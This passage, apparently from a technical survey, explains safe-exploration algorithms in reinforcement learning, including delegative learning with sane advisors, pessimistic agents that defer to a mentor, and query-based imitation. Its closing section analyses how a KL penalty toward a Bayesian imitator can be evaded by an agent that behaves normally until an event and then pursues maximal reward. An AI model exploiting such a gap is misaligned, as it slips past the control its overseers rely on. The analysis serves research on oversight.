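Later in 2017, Kosoy replaced β-rationality with a condition that says much less about how well the advisor performs. The 2019 paper states it in terms of two sets of actions. A⁰(s) contains the actions that avoid traps in state s, which are those with the highest limiting value. A*(s) contains the actions that are exactly optimal in s for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. An advisor policy υ is ε-sane if, in every state s,

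(i) υ(a | s) > 0 only if a belongs to A⁰(s), and

(ii) υ(a | s) > ε for at least one a in A*(s).

Condition (i) says that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value. Condition (ii) says that it takes some optimal action with a probability above ε. An advisor can meet both conditions and still perform poorly, because some actions in A⁰ are not in A*. A needless detour of fifty steps is one example, since the value it loses vanishes in the limit but is never zero. A surgeon who wastes time on 98 per cent of decisions, but never does permanent harm and takes the best action on the remaining 2 per cent, is 0.01-sane. The surgeon's most common action can be a bad one, which β-rationality does not allow.

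Both conditions are necessary in the earlier example, where a familiar action gives 1/2 per step and an untried one leads to 1 per step forever in the good world but 0 in the bad one. Suppose the agent can delegate to an advisor who is 0.05-sane in both worlds. In the bad world, condition (i) keeps the advisor from ever taking the untried action. In the good world, condition (ii) makes the advisor take it with probability above 0.05 on each delegation. If the advisor takes it, the agent knows that it is in the good world and has already reached the higher reward.

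Each time the advisor takes the familiar action, the good world becomes less likely. In that world, an advisor would decline the untried action k times in a row with a probability of at most 0.95^k, or about 0.6 per cent for k = 100. An agent that gives up after 100 delegations still has an expected loss of up to about 3,000 over a million steps, because a wrong conclusion leads to a loss of 1/2 on almost every later step. After 256 delegations, the expected loss from a wrong conclusion is below 1. In this example, the necessary number of delegations grows only logarithmically with the horizon, but the agent still has to know how far ahead it is planning.

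Without condition (ii), the advisor could take the familiar action forever in both worlds. The agent would then learn nothing by delegating and would again have regret of at least T/4 in one of the worlds. Without condition (i), the agent could enter a trap by delegating, and it could no longer conclude that an action is safe because the advisor took it.

ε-sanity is not simply a weaker version of β-rationality. It allows far worse performance but is stricter about traps, since it requires the probability of a ruinous action to be exactly zero. A soft maximizer that takes every action with positive probability can be β-rational but is not ε-sane if any of its actions leads to a trap. The objection about soft choices therefore does not arise for the later theorems, because they exclude such an advisor.

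The new condition comes with other restrictions. The agent must observe its rewards, and Kosoy's proof covers only finite MDPs. Total regret is of order n^(3/4) instead of n^(2/3). At n = 10¹², ignoring constants, this is 0.001 per step rather than 0.0001. The 2017 version of condition (ii) was slightly more lenient than the 2019 version because it accepted a nearly optimal action if the total reward lost by taking it goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Kosoy's 2019 paper has a bound of the same order in the horizon and states explicitly how regret depends on ε and the number of hypotheses.

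### Why the agent has to surpass its advisor

An agent that delegates every step to a sane advisor avoids traps, but it can still perform poorly, because a sane advisor may choose actions at random. Kosoy shows this with a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards and no choice affects what is available later. There are no traps, so every action satisfies condition (i). An advisor who chooses uniformly at random among A actions picks the best one with probability 1/A, which satisfies condition (ii) for every ε below 1/A.

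If one of ten actions always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, this advisor gets 0.1 per step on average. An agent that always delegates has a regret of 0.9 per step however long it runs. In any bandit where the actions differ in average reward, the regret per step from always delegating to this advisor likewise never shrinks. A theorem that guarantees vanishing regret with every ε-sane advisor therefore implies that the agent will eventually outperform some of its advisors by a wide margin.

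The agent learns from the random advisor that all ten actions are safe. It can then try them on its own, compare the rewards and settle on the best. It needs the advisor only for what would be too dangerous to learn by trial.

This division of labour works only if the agent observes its rewards. Suppose only one of two actions gives reward, and the agent sees no rewards and delegates to an advisor who picks at random. The agent's observations are the same whichever action gives reward, so in at least one of the two cases it gets at most half of the achievable reward. β-rationality rules out this advisor, because an advisor who is equally likely to take either action satisfies it only if both are optimal. An advisor who only knows what to avoid can therefore be enough when the agent sees its own rewards, but if the agent has to learn the reward from the advisor, the advisor's behaviour must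 indicate the best action.

### Asking for roll-outs instead of actions

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) proposes a form of help that requires no judgement from the helper. The agent specifies a policy and requests a roll-out, a trial run that shows which states the policy leads to. In Kosoy's a-safe world, the agent could request a roll-out that begins with action b, see it end in s₂, and then take action a itself.

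Their algorithm requests roll-outs only when it needs them. They prove that in a large class of multichain MDPs, its "active regret" after T steps is of order √T and it uses on the order of log T roll-out transitions. Ignoring constants, a million steps would give a regret of 1,000 and use about 14 roll-out transitions. In grid-world experiments, the algorithm outperformed UCRL and R-Max, two optimistic algorithms that cannot ask for help.

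These rates are much better than n^(2/3) or n^(3/4), but they do not hold in every environment. Plaut and colleagues note that the regret bound depends on a parameter γ*, unrelated to the discount factor, which roughly measures how much loss an action can cause. In the worst case, this makes the bound linear in T. An action that leads to a trap can cause a loss proportional to T, so a bound that scales with the loss from a single action may be uninformative in the environments where the agent most needs help.

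Roll-outs also differ from delegation in the help they require. They do not need an advisor who knows which actions are safe, but someone or something has to carry out the agent's untested policy without suffering the consequences. A sufficiently accurate simulator or an expendable copy of a machine can do this. A surgical robot cannot safely test on a patient whether a cut is fatal, but an experienced surgeon can take over the decision without having to demonstrate the fatal cut.

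## Delegative reinforcement learning: the algorithm and its regret bound

Kosoy's 2019 algorithm is posterior sampling with an added safety check. Before each step, the agent checks whether an ε-sane advisor could have taken the planned action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. If not, it delegates the step to the advisor.

### What the agent starts with

The agent has a finite list of N joint hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and the advisor is ε-sane under each of them. All the hypotheses share the same states, actions, starting state and reward function, so the agent knows the reward for each state. It does not know where each action leads or how the advisor behaves. Each hypothesis starts with probability 1/N.

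For each hypothesis, the agent computes a policy to follow if that hypothesis is true. In every state, this policy chooses an action that is optimal in the long run and that the advisor would take with probability above ε. Condition (ii) of ε-sanity guarantees that such an action exists.

The designer also chooses two numbers, T and η. In Kosoy's notation, T is the length of the interval between draws, not of the whole run. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below η.

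### One interval, step by step

1. The agent draws a hypothesis according to its current probabilities and keeps it for T steps.
2. On each step, it looks up the action that this hypothesis's policy prescribes in the present state.
3. It goes through all the hypotheses still on the list. If the advisor's probability of taking that action in that state is zero under any of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
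4. It observes the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action. It then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.

The check in step 3 uses only the agent's own models of the advisor, without consulting the real advisor. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, an action can pass only if the real advisor sometimes takes it, so by condition (i) of ε-sanity the action avoids traps.

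The check depends on which actions the advisor takes, not on their consequences. If the advisor never takes an action under one of the hypotheses, that action fails the check and the agent delegates, even if the action is harmless under every hypothesis.

When the agent discards the hypothesis it is following before the interval ends, it does not draw a new one until the next interval. Until then, it takes an action that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis, or delegates if no such action exists. These steps are safe but may yield little reward. If several actions qualify, Kosoy's pseudocode uses the last one on the list, regardless of how good it is.

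Keeping a hypothesis for T steps gives the agent time to carry out a plan. Suppose a robot in a long corridor does not know whether its charging station is at the left or the right end. If it drew a new hypothesis on every step, it would keep turning round. If it keeps each hypothesis for long enough, it can reach one end and find out.

The threshold η lets the agent take what Kosoy calls calculated risks. Without it, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could still block an action, and the agent would delegate to settle a question whose answer is already nearly certain. The drawback is that the agent may discard the true hypothesis.

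### Three runs

In the two-world example, suppose the a-safe world is the real one, but the agent draws the b-safe hypothesis. The agent therefore plans to take b, which the advisor never takes under the a-safe hypothesis, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes a, which rules out the b-safe hypothesis.

The agent has just discarded the hypothesis it was following, so for the rest of the interval it looks for an action the advisor might take under the only remaining hypothesis, and finds action a. From the next interval on, it draws the a-safe hypothesis every time. If it had drawn the a-safe hypothesis first, it could not have taken action a because of the b-safe hypothesis, and it would have delegated just the same.

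A second example adds a safe but poorer action, c. The agent starts in a mediocre state with a reward of 1/2, and c keeps it there. One of the actions a and b leads to a good state with a reward of 1, and the other leads to a trap with a reward of 0 forever. The advisor knows whether a or b is the good action, but the agent does not. The advisor takes c 95 per cent of the time and the good action 5 per cent of the time, so it is ε-sane for any ε below 0.05.

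The agent delegates whichever hypothesis it draws, because the other one blocks the planned action. If the advisor takes c, the agent learns nothing, because c is equally likely under both hypotheses. Once the advisor takes a or b, the agent knows which hypothesis is true and takes that action forever.

This takes 20 delegations on average. The advisor takes c in 19 of them, losing 1/2 each time, so the agent's expected regret is about 9.5 however long it runs. Acting alone, the advisor would earn 0.525 per step, and its regret over a million steps would be about 475,000.

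In both examples the agent delegates at the start, but it may also need the advisor much later. Suppose two hypotheses about a surgical robot agree on everything except one rare emergency, which first occurs after 100,000 steps. The agent works alone until then, since no remaining hypothesis blocks its actions, and delegates when the emergency occurs. Kosoy's theorem limits how often the agent delegates but not when, so the advisor has to remain available.

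### The theorem

Theorem 1 bounds the agent's normalized regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, with each in turn taken as the truth. With A for the number of actions, the bound is

average regret ≤ C · [ηN + t̄/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)T ln N / η²)(1/ε + A)].

C is a fixed constant that Kosoy does not calculate. The four terms account for the regret from discarding the true hypothesis, replanning after each interval, learning from reward, and delegating.

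**Discarding the truth (ηN).** Suppose there are two actions, both safe. One pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and the agent has two hypotheses about which is which. Under both hypotheses the advisor chooses an action by coin toss, so the agent never delegates. Each result shifts the odds between the hypotheses by a factor of 1.5. If η = 0.1, the agent discards a hypothesis once the results against it outnumber those for it by six, which makes the odds against it about 11 to 1.

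The agent discards the true hypothesis in about 8 per cent of runs. It then takes the worse action forever and loses 0.2 per step. In an environment with traps it could do much worse, because it may have discarded the hypothesis that would have blocked a fatal action.

The general bound holds because the agent's probabilities are calibrated. When the agent discards a hypothesis to which it assigns a probability below η, the chance that this hypothesis is true is also below η. It can discard at most N − 1 hypotheses, so the total risk of discarding the true one is at most η(N − 1). The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the agent avoids every trap, but the risk goes to zero if the designer lowers η as γ approaches 1.

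The **replanning term**, t̄/T, accounts for the loss when the agent ends an interval in a worse position than the best policy would have reached. If all its actions have avoided traps, the disadvantage is temporary. Kosoy measures it with t, the fastest rate at which any state's value changes with the discount factor, for discount factors between γ and 1. For example, if a state is fifty unrewarded steps away from a reward of 1 forever, its value is γ⁵⁰ and t is about 50. One recoverable error loses at most about t(1 − γ) in normalized value. Discounting makes all but about the first 1/((1 − γ)T) intervals negligible, so the total loss is of order t/T. The bound uses t̄, the average of t over hypotheses.

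This step would fail if the agent entered a trap, because the loss would then stay roughly constant as γ approaches 1. An earlier version of the work, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), makes the same point using episodic regret. Episodic regret usually omits lasting damage, but a policy that makes no irreversible errors causes none, so its true regret is close to its episodic regret when the episodes are long enough.

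A designer may find t hard to estimate. *More precise regret bound for DRL*, which proves a version of the theorem with the same dependence on γ, bounds it by the time that the environment takes to settle under an optimal policy. If the distribution over states comes within Fλⁿ of its long-run pattern after n steps, and that pattern repeats at most every P steps, then

t ≤ F(1 + λ)/(1 − λ) + P.

With F = 1 and P = 1, t is at most 20 when λ = 0.9 and at most 200 when λ = 0.99.

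The last two terms of the theorem depend on how much the agent can still learn.

### Why the agent runs out of things to ask

Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is about which hypothesis is true. With N equally likely hypotheses it is ln N, which is about 0.69 for two and 2.3 for ten. The information an observation provides is the average amount by which it reduces entropy. The agent cannot gain more than ln N in total, so if every delegation provides at least some fixed amount of information, the agent can delegate only a limited number of times.

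When the agent delegates because its planned action has failed the check, two hypotheses disagree about the advisor. The drawn hypothesis gives the advisor a probability above ε of taking the action, and at least one other hypothesis gives it zero. Both have a probability of at least η, or the agent would have discarded them. Watching what the advisor does is therefore informative. Kosoy proves that the information is at least

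η ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1)).

For small ε this is roughly ηε/e, where e is about 2.718. For ε = 0.1 it is 0.038η. With η = 0.01, the expected number of delegations is at most about 1,800 for two hypotheses and 6,100 for ten, even if the agent runs forever.

The same calculation applies to the second example, where each delegation has a 5 per cent chance of resolving ln 2 nats of uncertainty. Its expected information gain is therefore 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035 nats. Over the expected 20 delegations, the total is ln 2 nats, which equals the initial uncertainty.

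The agent also delegates when it has discarded the drawn hypothesis and no action is acceptable under all the others. The advisor must take one of the A actions, so at least one of them has an average probability of 1/A or more. Some remaining hypothesis rules that action out, so the advisor's choice is again informative. This case accounts for the A in the factor 1/ε + A.

**Delegating (the fourth term).** The expected total number of delegations is of order ln N/(ηε), leaving A aside. The proof pessimistically assumes that each delegation could ruin the whole interval, which accounts for about (1 − γ)T of normalized utility. In the second example, the actual loss is at most half of one step's reward. The proof also compares the agent with a version of itself that has drawn the true hypothesis. The agent draws the true hypothesis with a probability of at least η, so this comparison introduces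 another factor of 1/η. Multiplying these quantities gives (1 − γ)T ln N/(η²ε).

**Learning from reward (the third term).** An agent that follows a false hypothesis may earn less than it could, but only if its expected reward depends on which hypothesis is true. The rewards it receives are therefore evidence about which one is true. Let Δ be the average reward per step that the agent loses in an interval because it may have drawn a false hypothesis. Kosoy shows that what happens in the interval carries at least 2ηΔ² of information.

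The sum of Δ² over all intervals is then at most ln N/(2η). There are about 1/((1 − γ)T) intervals, so the average of Δ² is at most about (1 − γ)T ln N/(2η), and the average loss is at most the square root of this. With two hypotheses and η = 0.01, for example, the agent can lose 0.1 per step in at most about 3,500 intervals, because losing that much in more intervals would require it to gain more information than is available.

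These arguments require the agent's probabilities to be a true posterior, but those probabilities stop being one once the agent sets some of them to zero. Kosoy solves this with an imaginary environment that sends the agent an extra signal. The signal reveals the true hypothesis if its probability is about to fall below η, and is blank otherwise. A blank signal rules out every hypothesis below η, so discarding them is a valid Bayesian update. The imaginary and real environments differ only if the agent would have discarded the true hypothesis, so moving from one to the other adds a term of order ηN.

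### Choosing η and T

A high η makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis, but a low η makes each delegation less informative. A long interval reduces the loss from replanning, but the agent then follows false hypotheses for longer. The table uses 1 − γ = 10⁻⁸, a horizon of 100 million steps, and sets every quantity except η, T and γ to 1.

| η | T | Discarding the truth | Replanning | Learning from reward | Delegating |
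|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 |

Normalized regret cannot exceed 1, so a bound with a term of 1 says nothing. The first row balances all four terms. It follows a general rule, in which η shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Substituting these into the theorem gives

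- ηN: (1 − γ)^(1/4);
- t̄/T: (1 − γ)^(1/4);
- learning from reward: the square root of (1 − γ)^(1 − 1/4 − 1/4), which is (1 − γ)^(1/4);
- delegating: (1 − γ)^(1 − 1/4 − 1/2), which is again (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Setting η and T to other powers of 1 − γ does not improve the rate in this theorem. To make the first two terms shrink faster, η would have to fall faster and T rise faster, and both changes make the last two terms shrink more slowly. A better rate would need a different proof or algorithm.

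The number of delegations is of order 1/η, or (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, the agent delegates to the advisor 100 times over a horizon of 100 million steps and 1,000 times over a horizon of a trillion, so the fraction of steps it delegates falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

The theorem states this as a bound on the probability of more than K delegations:

average probability ≤ C · [ηN + (ln N / (Kη))(1/ε + A)].

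The ηN appears here too because the count is only under control while the true hypothesis is on the list.

### Putting numbers in

Corollary 1 uses values of η and T that also take the other quantities into account. For γ close enough to 1, it gives

regret ≤ C · [N⁶ ln N · (1/ε + A)(t̄ + 1)(1 − γ)]^(1/4).

Unlike the theorem, this bound holds for each hypothesis separately. Regret is never negative, so if its average over N hypotheses is at most x, the regret for any one of them is at most Nx. This step accounts for four of the six powers of N.

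Suppose C = 1, ε = 0.1, t̄ = 1 and there are two actions. For N = 2, the factor in front of 1 − γ is 64 × 0.693 × 12 × 2, or about 1,065. To bring regret below 0.1, the whole bracket must be below 0.0001. This requires 1 − γ to be below about 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a horizon of about 11 million steps, or four months at one decision per second. Under the corollary, the agent makes a new draw about every 40 steps and the discard threshold is 2.5 per cent. The probability of more than 7,900 delegations is at most 0.2.

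For N = 10, 1 − γ has to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹², which makes the horizon 550 billion steps, or about 17,500 years at one decision per second. An advisor ten times less reliable, with ε = 0.01, would lengthen the horizon by a factor of only 8.5. Halving the regret target always multiplies the horizon by 16.

If the ten hypotheses really are equally likely, a designer might accept a guarantee on average regret instead. By the same calculation, an average below 0.1 takes 55 million steps for N = 10. But the average can be low even when the loss under one hypothesis is large.

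All these figures depend on C, which is unknown, and they are upper bounds. In the two-world example, which also has N = 2, the agent needs only one delegation and has no regret. The theorem shows that regret per step vanishes and at what rate, but it is a poor guide to how long a particular agent will take to learn.

The dependence on N is a more serious obstacle than the constant. An MDP with ten states and two actions has 20 state-action pairs. Even if each pair always leads to the same next state, there are 10²⁰ possible transition rules. An agent that listed them all would need a horizon of more than 10¹²⁷ steps for the same guarantee, with the other numbers unchanged. The bounds for communicating MDPs avoid this because they depend on the numbers of states and actions, not on a list of complete environments. Kosoy expects that similar bounds are possible with delegation, but leaves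 them to future work.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem covers finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. In the 2017 version, Kosoy shows that an agent can also learn with countably infinitely many hypotheses, in the sense that regret under each one still goes to zero as γ approaches 1, but the result gives no rate that holds for all of them. The explicit bounds assume that all hypotheses start with equal probability. According to *More precise regret bound for DRL*, the analysis can and should be extended to unequal priors.

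The proof for an extended version of the setting assumes that the agent can reach every state from the starting state, and discards any state it cannot reach. Discarding these states does not change what can happen to the agent. The assumption does not limit the result to ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always get back to where it was, although one reader of the 2017 essay suspected that it did. Being able to reach a state does not imply being able to leave it. In the a-safe world, the agent can reach s₂ in one step and never return, so the assumption holds even though s₂ is a trap.

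A more demanding assumption is that the true hypothesis is on the list. Suppose action b is fatal, but under every hypothesis on the list it is harmless and the advisor sometimes takes it. Then b passes the check, and the agent may take it on the first step without delegating. The algorithm protects the agent only from dangerous actions that the advisor avoids under at least one hypothesis on the list.

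It also has no good way to handle evidence that the list is wrong. If the agent observes something that was impossible under all the remaining hypotheses, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Kosoy allows any behaviour in this case and suggests resetting the probabilities to 1/N. The theorem applies only if the true hypothesis was on the original list. In that case, the agent can make such an observation only after discarding the true hypothesis, and the ηN term already covers that risk.

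η and T depend on γ, so the designer has to fix the horizon in advance. γ must also be close enough to 1 for the long-run optimal actions to be the best ones under every hypothesis.

Starting with a low γ and raising it later would not remove the difficulty. Ignoring constants, an agent tuned to γ = 0.999 discards hypotheses with a probability below about 0.18, compared with 0.01 when 1 − γ = 10⁻⁸. The agent with the shorter horizon loses less from a trap, so it can take more risk. But if it enters a trap while γ is low, it will still be there after the designer raises γ.

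### Later work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supported the research. Its announcement, *New paper* (2019), describes the goal as a deep understanding of learning systems that keep a human in the loop and come with formal guarantees. The models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions, according to the announcement. It also mentions two groups of results that the paper leaves out, one on states in which the reward signal or the advice is no longer reliable and the other on catastrophes that the advisor could not prevent alone.

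Kosoy has continued to relax the assumptions. In a discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy describes the method as simplifying the problem as much as necessary while keeping some of its core difficulty, then removing the simplifications. The step from β-rational to ε-sane advisors is one example. A later protocol, Hippocratic timeline-driven learning (HTDL), assumes even less.

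The requirement that one of the agent's hypotheses be true later became the subject of a separate mathematical framework, infra-Bayesianism, which is meant to handle "non-realizability" in reinforcement learning, where none of the hypotheses is exactly true. Kosoy described the framework in a series of posts written with Alex Appel and presented it in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). By 2023 it had become part of a broader programme. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a hypothetical protocol, based on a version of infra-Bayesianism, in which an AI system would learn a user's values and act on them.

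## Deferring to a mentor under pessimistic Bayesian beliefs

Kosoy's algorithm needs a finite list of hypotheses, each of them an MDP. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) drop both restrictions. Their agent considers a countable, possibly infinite set of world models, and in each model the next observation may depend on the whole history. They point out that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever sees the same state twice. If the environment also changes over time, an action that was safe before may no longer be safe. As in Kosoy's setting, the agent can let an advisor, whom Cohen and Hutter call a mentor, choose the action for a step.

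### Planning for the worst plausible model

The agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fixed number β between 0 and 1. A policy's pessimistic value is the lowest normalized value it has in any of the kept models. The agent prefers the policy with the highest pessimistic value,

Y = max over policies π of min over kept models ν of V(π, ν).

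Suppose a surgical robot can remove a growth quickly, remove it carefully, or remove only part of it. It has three models of the patient, with the posterior probabilities in brackets.

| Policy | Ordinary growth (0.80) | Bleeds easily (0.15) | Encloses an artery (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick removal | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Careful removal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Partial removal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

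With β = 0.7, the robot keeps only the first model and chooses quick removal. With β = 0.9, it also keeps the second. The worst-case values of quick, careful and partial removal are then 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, so it chooses careful removal. With β = 0.99, it keeps all three models, the worst-case values fall to 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and it chooses partial removal. A Bayes-optimal agent would choose quick removal for its expected value of 0.81, despite a 5 per cent chance of killing the patient.

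### When the agent defers

A pessimistic agent avoids experiments, so it needs the mentor to show it better policies. It therefore also keeps a posterior over models of the mentor's policy. On each step, it does the following:

1. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random from its posteriors and computes X, the value of the drawn mentor policy in the drawn world.
2. It draws a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
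3. It defers to the mentor if X > Y + Z or if Y = 0. Otherwise it follows its pessimistic policy.

Suppose the robot is certain that its mentor always removes growths carefully. With β = 0.7, Y is 0.9 and X is at most 0.8, so the robot never defers. With β = 0.9, Y is 0.7. With probability 0.8 the robot draws the first model, which gives X = 0.8. Z then falls below X − Y = 0.1 with probability 0.05, so the robot defers on 4 per cent of such steps. With β = 0.99, Y is 0.4 and the robot defers on 18 per cent.

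The condition Y = 0 covers situations in which every available action might be ruinous. In Kosoy's two-world example, an agent with β = 0.9 considers both worlds and defers because each action ends all reward in one of them. With β = 0.4, it would consider only one world and might take the fatal action immediately.

Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one uses random draws only to decide whether to defer, not to choose its own actions.

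### Performance in the limit

The theorems assume that the true world model is in the agent's set, that the mentor's true policy is in its set of mentor models, and that the rewards it actually receives never fall below some positive number. Let V_t(agent) be the value of the agent's pessimistic policy in the true environment after its history up to step t, and V_t(mentor) the value of the mentor's policy after the same history. With probability 1,

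lim inf [V_t(agent) − V_t(mentor)] ≥ 0 as t → ∞,

and the probability of deferring goes to zero. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and hardly ever needs help.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy keeps looking better by a fixed margin under some pair of models that remains plausible. The agent then keeps deferring with at least some fixed probability, and so it learns the consequences of the mentor's next k actions. Any remaining advantage must come from rewards more than k steps away, which are worth at most γᵏ after discounting. Since this holds for every k, the advantage cannot stay above a fixed margin.

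Both values start from the history the agent has actually had, so the performance theorem, like asymptotic optimality, gives no protection against traps.

The agent can also surpass its mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who tosses a fair coin each step to choose between "heads", which pays 1, and "tails", which pays 1/2. For every β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, with probability 1, so raising β does not turn the agent into a copy of the mentor. They also expect the agent to outperform human mentors on many tasks, because people often overlook patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, but this argument is informal.

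### Events that have never happened

Protection against traps comes from a separate theorem about unprecedented events. An event E is any set of histories that each end with an action, such as "the robot has just cut an artery". If a program can recognize E quickly enough, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world model, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on E. The mentor may still cause E. If the mentor would never do so, E probably never happens.

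The agent does not need to be told which events are catastrophic. For every event E that the theorem covers, the agent's set of models contains a copy of the true model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value, c_E. While the agent keeps the copy among its plausible models, every policy that would cause E on the next step has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent either finds a better policy or defers to the mentor.

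The agent always keeps the copy if its posterior probability is above 1 − β. This can fail only if the posterior of the true model falls very low, and the probability that it ever falls to 1/k of its prior is at most 1/k. Setting k = c_E · w(μ)/(1 − β) gives the bound. Because a low posterior is the proof's only point of failure, the bound for one event also holds jointly for all events whose constant is at least as large.

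The agent treats harmless novelties the same way as dangerous ones. If the mentor causes E and the agent still receives a positive reward, this refutes the doomed copy, and the agent can cause E itself from then on. Some events are unavoidable, such as reaching the one-millionth step, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably let the mentor take that step.

More complex events require more pessimism. The prior probability of the doomed copy is c_E · w(μ), which is lower if E takes longer to describe. Suppose each extra bit of program length halves a model's prior, w(μ) is 0.01, and describing E takes 20 extra bits. To keep the risk below 1 per cent, 1 − β must be about 10⁻¹⁰. For an event that takes 40 bits, it must be about 10⁻¹⁶. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for the first N steps, after which the true model may have a much higher probability.

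The time it takes to recognize an event also matters. The agent's set contains all world models that a program can run within some limit on time and memory, and the doomed copy must stay within that limit while checking for E on every step. If the limit is polynomial time, the theorem does not cover an event that takes exponential time to recognize.

One such event is the agent taking an action that the mentor would never take. If a program can recognize this event within the limit, the probability that it ever happens goes to zero as β approaches 1.

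### Limits instead of a regret rate

These results cover far more environments than Kosoy's theorem, and their performance guarantee does not require a sane mentor. However, they compare the agent with the mentor rather than with the best policy, and they don't quantify how long the agent takes to catch up. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in general environments, apart from bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy.

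The computations are infeasible in general. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for an approximate version of their agent evaluates every possible future up to a planning horizon. With γ = 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, that horizon is 459 steps, which gives more than 10²⁷⁶ futures even if each step has only four possible outcomes.

Plaut and colleagues object to two requirements that this method shares with Kosoy's. The prior must contain the true world model or an approximation of it, and the agent must be able to compute or approximate the posterior. A finite list of environments satisfies both, but they consider such a list unrealistic in many applications. Their own agents measure how far a new situation is from familiar ones and need no posterior.

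### Imitation that asks when its models disagree

An agent that only has to behave like its mentor does not need a world model. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an agent that copies a demonstrator in an environment that never resets. The agent starts with a countable set of demonstrator models and updates their probabilities only on steps the demonstrator takes.

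The imitator keeps every model whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that model and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it, and queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose the demonstrator is a surgeon and the imitator keeps two models. One gives cutting a probability of 0.7 and sealing 0.3, while the other gives 0.5 to each. The imitator then cuts with probability 0.5, seals with probability 0.3 and queries with probability 0.2. If any kept model gives cutting a probability of 0, only the surgeon can cut.

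Let θ_t be the probability of a query on step t, A the number of actions and w the prior probability of the true demonstrator model. Then

E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ A(24/w + 12)/α³.

The imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often. The bound implies that the expected number of queries in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3). With probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator also keeps the true model on every step and therefore never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take.

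A lower α makes the imitator safer but weakens the bound on queries. With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, there is at least a 99 per cent probability that the imitator always keeps the true model. But the right-hand side of the bound is about 5 × 10¹¹, so the bound does not rule out a query on every one of the first 500 billion steps.

The imitator needed far less help in a simulation of a travel agency, where it learned to choose restaurants for three demanding clients. It began with about half a million models of the employee who normally made these choices. On average, requests arrived on three eighths of the 32,768 steps, and the imitator queried the employee about 487 times per run. Clients would have left the agency if the recommendations had clearly stopped matching their tastes, but none did in any of the 20 runs.

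The guarantee is much weaker for events that the demonstrator would cause with a small positive probability p. The imitator's probability of causing such an event is still bounded, but as p falls, the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/(log(1/p))³. With the same α and w, the bound for a run of 1,000 steps is uninformative unless p is below 10^(−200,000). Cohen and colleagues name two further weaknesses. The true demonstrator model has to be in the set, and the designer has to estimate its prior probability to choose a suitable α.

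### Staying close to an imitated policy

Developers of language models use a related precaution. They first train a model to predict text, then improve it by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average evidence an observer gets from the new model's outputs that the original did not produce them.

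*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this precaution can fail if the original model is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person. Suppose the person never takes some action, but the imitator cannot rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.001. An agent that also takes it with probability 0.001 can have zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

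Their main theorem uses a construction much like the doomed copy. For every model of the person, there is a variant that behaves identically until some event E happens and then pursues the highest possible reward. No data can distinguish the two before E, so the imitator can't rule out the variant. The doomed copy gives Cohen and Hutter's agent a reason to avoid E, whereas the variant here allows the agent to pursue reward after E with a small increase in divergence.

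This penalty depends mainly on how long a description of E and the agent's goal has to be, and not directly on how much the imitator has learned. More training helps only because the simplest events will already have happened, but the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

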